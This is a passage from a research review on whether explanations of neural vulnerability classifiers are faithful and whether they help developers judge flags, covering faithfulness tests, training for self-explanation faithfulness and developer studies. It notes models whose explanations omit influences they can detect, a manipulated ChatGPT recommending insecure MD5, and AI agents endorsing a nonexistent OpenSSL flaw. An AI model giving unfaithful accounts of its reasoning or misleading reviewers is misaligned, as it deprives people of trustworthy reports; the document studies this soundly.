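A text can also cite the right lines but give the wrong reason. Suppose a classifier detects missing bounds checks. One text about the QEMU function reads "No check limits `s->reg`", and another reads "No lock protects `s->reg`". Both cite the line that reads the array, so their sufficiency and necessity results are identical. The invented figures below show how other edits could distinguish them.

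| Edit | p | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | – |
| Add a lock | 0.88 | The missing lock was not the reason |
| Add a check on `s->reg` | 0.20 | The missing check may have been the reason |
| Add an `if` statement that checks something irrelevant | 0.87 | The classifier does not respond to just any check |

If the irrelevant `if` statement had also lowered the output to 0.20, the text about the bounds check would have overstated the classifier's understanding. This kind of test is harder to automate than deleting the cited lines because the edits must fit each explanation's claim.

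### Training models to report what influenced them

Some researchers now use such tests to train models. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) insert a word or phrase into a question and compare the model's answers before and after. In one example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. If adding the word "secretly" changes the answer to wanting to take credit, a faithful explanation should mention that word.

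Let I be 1 if the insertion changed the answer and 0 otherwise, and let M be 1 if the explanation mentions the insertion and 0 otherwise. The model receives a reward of 1 when I = M and 0 otherwise, so it is rewarded for mentioning insertions that changed the answer and omitting those that did not. Cheah and colleagues measure success by the correlation between I and M over a whole dataset, which is zero for a model that mentions every insertion or none.

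Training raised this correlation from near zero to as much as 0.664, and to 0.691 on one kind of question absent from the training data. After ordinary supervised training, the models could predict which insertions would change their answers, but their explanations still did not mention those insertions. An explanation can therefore leave out usable information that the model has about what influences its answers.

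The questions concerned everyday situations and simple inferences, not code. For a vulnerability classifier, the insertion could be a suspicious variable name, a comment or code that never runs. The reward can be computed from the classifier's output alone, so it could also be used to train a separate explainer. But models trained on random words learned little or nothing about disclosing the influence of a user's stated opinion, and training on opinions transferred no better to random words. An explainer that learned to report misleading names might therefore still fail to report other misleading cues, such as the length of a function.

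It is also difficult to check automatically whether a text mentions the inserted item. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* searches for the word itself, which misses synonyms and would count a statement that the word was irrelevant as a mention. In code, "the index" and `s->reg` may refer to the same thing, so searching for the variable's name would miss some faithful explanations.

Attributions can also be used to train models. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) trained models on one-word explanations built from attributions. The models' explanations became more faithful in every classification task tested, with signs of improvement on longer explanations and unseen tasks. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2026) trained models to prefer explanations that agree with attributions.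 This improved agreement without reducing task accuracy, while supervised training on the same data improved agreement much less. Sun also uses highlights to guide how explanations are written, and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) puts the attributions for question-answering models directly into words.

An explanation that closely follows an attribution repeats its mistakes. Attribution methods can disagree about whether the same function call counts for or against flagging code as vulnerable, as integrated gradients and LIME did for VulDeePecker, so explainers trained on different methods' attributions could contradict each other. It is therefore reasonable to aim for agreement with attributions only when the attribution method has proved reliable on the classifier being explained.

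*FaithLM* (Chuang et al., 2026) scores an explanation without using attributions. It gives the model a hint that contradicts the explanation and bases the score on the model's response. It then rewrites the explanation to raise the score. On code, the response may reflect how easily the model's verdict changes rather than whether the explanation is faithful, since several language models flagged far more functions after being told only that an earlier analysis had found them vulnerable.

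Prompts that make explanations more convincing can also make them less faithful. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit a text, such as a film review, so that their own answer to a question about it would change. When the models first had to identify the important words, their edits became smaller and closer to what people would choose, but less faithful to the models' behaviour. A vulnerability explainer prompted to reason like a security expert might likewise write more convincing explanations that reveal less about the classifier.

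### What researchers have tested on source code

No published study appears to have tested whether a separate explainer's text reflects a vulnerability classifier's decision, either by keeping or removing the code it cites or by asking observers to predict the classifier's output. The table lists the closest studies and marks those on source code.

| Study | Input | Source code? | What was changed | Control |
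|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kong and colleagues | Network messages | No | Fields cited by the auditor | None reported |
| Mayne and colleagues | Records and moral dilemmas | No | Features of the question | Explanations by other models |
| Cheah and colleagues | Questions in ordinary language | No | Inserted words and opinions | Insertions that had no effect |
| Al Atiiq and colleagues | C and C++ functions | Yes | Parts of the model | None reported |
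| Li and colleagues | Code-analysis tasks | Yes | The model's internal activity | Random directions |
| Trad and colleagues | C and C++ functions | Yes | Descriptions the classifier reads | Shuffled descriptions |

When Trad and colleagues withheld VulnLens's descriptions, its F1 fell, so the classifier uses them. But the descriptions describe the code, not the classifier's reasons. For X-LocVul, people rated the texts, but nobody reran the classifier on altered code.

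Researchers could test this directly without much difficulty. They could train one classifier on data in which the vulnerable functions contain an unusual variable name, as in the test suggested for attribution methods, and a second on the same functions without the name. After confirming that only the first classifier's flags depend on the name, they would take functions that contain it and that both classifiers flag, and use the explainer to generate an explanation for each flag. A faithful explainer should mention the name only when explaining the first classifier's flags.

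## What developers gain from the text

An explanation can help a developer even if it does not reflect how the classifier reached its decision. The developer might judge more accurately whether a flag is right, finish the review sooner, understand the flaw better or write a better repair. One of these gains does not guarantee the others. A convincing text may shorten the review of a false flag because the developer wrongly accepts the flag, and a developer who feels well informed may still choose the wrong repair. Researchers can measure judgement, speed and repairs directly, but most have assessed understanding by asking developers for their opinion.

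### What developers and trainers think of the texts

Ni and colleagues asked ten developers with five to eight years of experience in software security to assess the forum answers that SVulD retrieves. Each developer received two vulnerable functions with five answers for each, for 20 responses in total. Developers found the text related to the function in 15 responses and useful for understanding the vulnerability in 13. They rated the explanation of the root cause favourably in nearly all the responses, but gave the explanation of the impact a low score in about half.

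The developers also sorted the five answers by usefulness. Ni and colleagues used mean average precision to compare this order with SVulD's. The measure is 1 if every useful answer comes ahead of every useless one. If the useful answers were in first and fourth place, the average precision for that function would be (1/1 + 2/4) / 2 = 0.75. SVulD's mean was 0.565, but the figure is hard to interpret because they do not define which answers counted as useful. The position of the best answer is easier to judge. In three responses, none of the answers was what the developer wanted. In the other 17, SVulD had placed the best answer in its top three 13 times, compared with about 10 times for a random order.

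The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the developers understood the functions better than they would have from the code alone. It also used only functions that were truly vulnerable, although about seven in ten of SVulD's flags in the main test were false. The developers therefore never saw an explanation of a false alarm, such as one that describes an out-of-bounds index in code that checks the index.

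*LLM4VFD*, a system that finds and explains commits that fix vulnerabilities, had a similar evaluation. In *Code Change Intention, Development Artifact and History Vulnerability* (2025), ten security experts read its analyses of 40 genuine fixes. They said the analysis helped them understand the commit's purpose in 38 cases and the root cause in 30, and made them more efficient in 32. Nobody timed them. Again there was no comparison group, and none of the commits they read had been wrongly flagged as a fix.

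SAFE explains the warnings of Semgrep, a rule-based analyser, so its results are evidence about explanatory text in general, not about neural classifiers. In *Explaining Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models*, four security trainers rated SAFE's explanations. They rated 90% good or very good for accuracy but 35% poor for relevance, partly because the versions for beginners and for more experienced developers overlapped. The trainers expected the explanations to help beginner and intermediate developers more than Semgrep's own messages do, but no beginners took part to test this.

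*Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (Johnson, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports that SAFE's designers had earlier tested a prototype on 20 students and professionals. The participants judged from screenshots whether warnings were real, using explanations written by GPT-4 for some warnings and messages from Qodana, a conventional analyser, for others. Thirteen of the 20 preferred the GPT-4 texts, but the texts did not clearly improve their judgement, so a preference for an explanation is poor evidence that it leads to better decisions. The ten people who began with the prototype classified 52% of the warnings correctly with it and 56% with Qodana. The ten who began with Qodana classified 30% correctly with the prototype and 24% with Qodana. Johnson and colleagues attribute the large gap between the groups to the order of the tools, though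 the first group may have been more skilled.

### Do explanations change decisions?

Sun and colleagues tested this with ten students who had one to three years of experience as developers or testers. The students examined six commits that the classifier had flagged as security patches, four correctly and two incorrectly. Five students saw the flag and the generated text, and the other five saw only the flag. All ten students could read the commit message and the code, and had ten minutes per commit to decide whether it fixed a vulnerability.

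| Commit | Flaw named in the text | Flag | Correct with text | Correct with flag only | Time with text | Time with flag only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moodle | Cross-site scripting | Right | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 121 s | 63 s |
| phpMyAdmin | Cross-site scripting | Right | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 111 s | 87 s |
| Graphite-web | Code execution | Right | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 135 s | 189 s |
| phpMyAdmin | SQL injection | Right | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 59 s | 169 s |
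| OkHttp | Remote code execution | Wrong | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 126 s | 121 s |
| OpenSSL | Information leak | Wrong | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 170 s | 157 s |
| All six | | | 23 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 120 s | 131 s |

Students with the text recognised true flags in 17 of 20 cases, compared with 14 of 20 for students without it, and rejected false flags in 6 of 10 cases, compared with 5 of 10. Sun and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in accuracy or time, so their conclusion that the text makes reviewers faster and more accurate on true flags is stronger than the evidence supports. The average saving of 11 seconds comes entirely from two commits, and students with the text were slower on the other four.

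Sun and colleagues also conclude that texts about false flags can mislead people. They report from the screen recordings that these texts seemed to confuse the students, who rated the two commits harder than the other group did. But the students with the text were no less accurate on false flags, and were about nine seconds slower on average. With five students in each group, one different answer changes a result by 20 percentage points, so the experiment cannot rule out a large benefit or a large harm.

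Du and colleagues ran a similar test with Vul-RAG's retrieved records. Six programmers with three to five years of experience in C or C++ judged ten functions, some vulnerable and some harmless but wrongly flagged. Each programmer saw five functions with only Vul-RAG's label and five with both the label and the record. Two groups of programmers swapped sets so that easy functions or skilled participants would not favour one condition. Accuracy was 77% with the record (about 23 of 30 answers) and 60% without it (18 of 30).

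Everyone saw the label, so the record could have caused the difference. But five extra correct answers from six people could easily be due to chance, and Du and colleagues report no significance test. They also do not separate true flags from false ones. Programmers could have improved by telling the two kinds apart better or, if most of the flags were right, by accepting more of both. The participants rated the records 3.00 out of 4 for helpfulness.

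*Large Language Models for Secure Code Assessment* (2024) found a much larger effect when it tested an editor tool called CodeGuardian on 22 professionals. Each assessed six pieces of code, one of which was harmless. The group with CodeGuardian had a median accuracy of 100% and took about 10 minutes, while the group with conventional tools had a median of 33% and took about 25 minutes. Both differences were significant. However, CodeGuardian uses a language model to find flaws as well as describe them, so participants could have done well by copying its verdicts. The study had no group that received the verdicts without the text, so it did not measure how much the text contributed.

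### An explainer in developers' own projects

Developers who know a project may be better at spotting a false explanation than students who see the code for the first time. In *Closing the Gap*, Steenhoek, Sivaraman and colleagues (2024) studied 17 professional developers at Microsoft who ran DeepVulGuard on code they worked on. The tool uses a version of CodeBERT to flag code and predict the type and location of the flaw. GPT-4 then checks each flag, discards those it classifies as false alarms, explains the rest and can suggest a fix.

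On a benchmark of Python code, 80% of DeepVulGuard's alerts were correct. In their own projects, mostly written in C# and TypeScript, developers considered only about nine of 51 alerts (18%) useful and free of significant problems. They blamed missing context for half of the alerts and wrongly recognised patterns for another three in ten. In one case, the tool warned that an attacker could redirect users to a malicious site, but the developer knew that the address came from an internal database.

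The developers rejected many of these alerts even though GPT-4 had endorsed and explained every one. This is some evidence that people don't accept whatever a fluent text describes, at least when they know the code well. More than half of these developers also had experience in building static analysis tools. But Steenhoek and colleagues used the developers' own judgement to decide which alerts were useful, so a false alert would have counted as a success if its explanation had persuaded a developer that it was real.

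Of the comments about explanations, 35% were positive, 42% were complaints that the text was too long, and 11% were complaints that it was too general. One developer usually read only one or two lines. Another 11% of the comments were about contradictions between the explanation and the proposed repair, such as a repair that used a function the explanation had warned against. Some developers understood a flaw better from the repair than from the description, because they could compare the bad code with the good.

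The study does not show whether the explanations saved time, because every developer used the whole tool. Steenhoek and colleagues cite an experiment by Fu and colleagues in which developers took 3–4 minutes to find the cause of a flaw and repair it with an AI tool, and 10–15 minutes without one. That experiment had six participants and one bug, and the tool did more than explain the flaw.

### Better repairs

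The best evidence on repairs comes from the second experiment by Johnson and colleagues, which again concerns a rule-based analyser. They compared the first version of SAFE with a redesigned one, in which a language model reads the analyser's rule and searches the project before writing its explanation. The new explanation starts with a short summary, describes each step of the data's path through the program, and proposes a repair that fits the project. Twenty-four people used both versions, for 15 minutes each, on different warnings from a Java application.

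| Measure | First version | Redesigned version | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings judged correctly | 46% | 53% | 0.59 |
| Time per warning | 5.1 min | 4.7 min | 0.21 |
| Proposed repairs rated correct | 19% | 41% | 0.069 |
| Usability score, out of 100 | 77.3 | 85.0 | 0.011 |

Only the improvement in usability was statistically significant. The share of correct repairs doubled, but the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio (0.93 to 7.09) is compatible with anything from no benefit to a very large one. Participants also made only 124 of the 240 possible decisions in the time allowed, so the experiment could not have detected a modest improvement in judgement.

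Because the text contains a proposed repair, a participant could answer correctly by repeating it. That would still be useful in practice, but it would not show that the participant understood the flaw. The redesign changed both the interface and the text, and participants mostly credited the clearer layout for the difference. Both versions gave explanations, so the experiment did not test how people would have done with the warning alone.

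Trust rose by only 0.04 on a five-point scale, although the new text was tied more closely to the code. In interviews, participants said that links to the code helped them find and understand a problem, but they based their trust on their own reading. Twenty of the 24 wanted the final decision to stay with the developer. This kind of text might be what reviewers of unreliable warnings need, because it helps them check a warning without making them more inclined to believe it.

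Two other experiments concern repairs by language models rather than explanations of flags. In *Helpful or Harmful?*, a pilot by Biolo, Tezza and colleagues (2026), eight doctoral students repaired Python programs with and without a chat assistant. Hidden tests checked whether each repair removed the flaw. Eight of 16 repairs passed with the assistant and seven of 16 without it, which is not a meaningful difference. Participants said they trusted the assistant's output with little checking. Biolo and colleagues plan a larger study with 60 freelance developers.

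Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, asked 111 students and 14 professionals to choose between pairs of AI-written patches. Apart from correctness, participants favoured patches with clear explanations of how they fixed the vulnerability. This preference improves repairs only if the clearly explained patches are also the better ones.

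### Can fluent text make false flags more convincing?

The table shows what each study measured and whether it could detect an effect on false flags. "Opinion" means the researchers relied on what participants said about the benefit.

| Study | Judgement | Speed | Understanding | Repairs | Compared with | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ni and colleagues | – | – | Opinion | – | Nothing | None |
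| *Code Change Intention, Development Artifact and History Vulnerability* | – | Opinion | Opinion | – | Nothing | None |
| *Explaining Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* | – | – | Opinion | – | Nothing | Not separated |
| Sun and colleagues | Measured | Measured | Opinion | – | Flag only | 2 of 6 |
| Du and colleagues | Measured | – | Opinion | – | Flag only | Some, not separated |
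| *Large Language Models for Secure Code Assessment* | Measured | Measured | – | – | Conventional tools | Not reported |
| Steenhoek and colleagues | Opinion | – | Opinion | Opinion | Nothing | Most alerts |
| Johnson and colleagues, second experiment | Measured | Measured | Opinion | Measured | Earlier explainer | 5 of 10 |
| Biolo and colleagues | – | Measured | – | Measured | No assistant | – |

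Only Sun and colleagues report separate results for false flags with and without text, and those rest on ten judgements in each group. Research on other tasks gives reasons for concern about automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They corrected wrong suggestions less often when a correction took extra effort and when they viewed AI more favourably. Rejecting a flag often takes more effort than accepting it, because the reviewer has to establish that the code is safe.

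Programmers can also rely too much on AI advice. Biolo and colleagues cite an experiment by Serafini and colleagues in which a manipulated version of ChatGPT recommended MD5, an insecure way to scramble passwords and other data. Neither warnings nor changes to the prompts overcame the participants' reliance on it.

Automation bias may be weaker in professional use. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that did not. In all four, experts did tasks from their own field, while many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the result. The rejected alerts in the DeepVulGuard study fit this pattern.

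Reviewers have to spend time on false reports even if they never believe them. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) reports that the open-source project curl closed its reward programme for bug reports after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. It also describes how more than 80 AI agents, some of them instructed to look for reasons to reject the claim, unanimously endorsed a nonexistent flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. A single test of the running code refuted the claim.

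That test was possible because the claim was specific. A reviewer can likewise quickly disprove a claim that the patched QEMU function is missing a check, whereas dismissing a bare flag means ruling out every kind of flaw. Liu and Gao similarly conclude from earlier experiments with people that explanations can increase over-reliance, but can reduce it when they make the advice easy to check. In their own experiment, language models also handled false claims of missing checks well, although people may behave differently.

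A vague explanation such as "improper validation of user-supplied input" sounds like a reason, but a reviewer can hardly prove it wrong. The texts for the two false flags in Sun and colleagues' experiment happened to differ in how specific they were. The OkHttp text gave improper validation as the cause, and students who saw it did slightly worse than those who didn't. The OpenSSL text gave a failure to initialise certain structures as the cause, and students who saw it did better than those who didn't. One commit of each kind is far too few to establish a pattern, but the difference suggests testing whether specific texts help reviewers recognise false flags better than vague ones do.

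An explanation that is easy to refute can also do harm. When a classifier correctly flags vulnerable code but the text gives the wrong cause, a careful reviewer may disprove the text and dismiss a real vulnerability. This is a practical risk because language models often give wrong explanations for correct verdicts.

### An experiment that could decide

Researchers could settle what developers gain from the text by showing them the same flags with only a label, with a vague text or with a specific text. Pairs of vulnerable and patched functions would provide true and false flags on nearly identical code, and tests would confirm which version is safe. A real explainer should write the specific texts, including those for patched functions, so that the false ones are as convincing as they would be in practice. The researchers could then make the vague texts by replacing the variables and missing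 checks with general phrases, without changing the length.

The two hypotheses predict different results for false flags. The percentages below are invented.

| Shown to the developer | False flags accepted if fluent text persuades | False flags accepted if specific claims are easier to refute |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 50% | 50% |
| Label and vague text | 65% | 50% |
| Label and specific text | 65% | 30% |

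Both effects could occur together, with vague texts raising acceptance and specific ones lowering it. The label-only condition is needed to tell these outcomes apart.

Overall accuracy would not be enough, because it depends on how many of the flags are true. A better measure is

J = A_true − A_false,

where A_true is the share of true flags that developers accept and A_false is the share of false flags that they accept. A developer who accepts everything scores 0, as does one who rejects everything. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, J was 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20 with the flag only and 0.85 − 0.40 = 0.45 with the text, if every wrong answer on a false flag was an acceptance. That difference points towards a benefit, but the sample is too small to support one.

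Each developer could review 27 flagged functions, nine in each condition. Six of each nine would be false flags and three would be true, which is close to the proportion among SVulD's flags. The proportion matters because people who expect most flags to be right will probably accept more of them. Different developers would see a given function in different conditions, and no developer would see both versions of a pair. At the 3.5 minutes per warning that Johnson and colleagues observed, the reviews would take about an hour and a half.

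The researchers would need about 390 judgements of false flags in each condition, or about 65 developers, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accepted false flags from 50% to 40%. They would need more if a few functions or developers accounted for much of the variation. Detecting a fall from 50% to 30% would take about a quarter as many judgements.

Researchers should pair some true flags with specific explanations that name the wrong cause, to measure how often developers dismiss a real flaw after disproving its explanation. They should also time acceptances and rejections separately, since accepting a false flag quickly is no benefit.

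The same developers could then repair the functions they believed to be vulnerable, and hidden tests like those of Biolo and colleagues could check the repairs. To show whether they understood the flaw, the developers could examine a new function with the same kind of flaw and no explanation. Those who had learned the cause should find the flaw more often than those who had only copied a suggested repair.

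Laboratory participants don't know the code as well as its owners do, so a follow-up study could run in developers' own projects, with the tool hiding the explanation for a randomly chosen half of the flags. Independent reviewers would have to determine which flags were correct, so that a developer's belief in a false explanation would count as an error.
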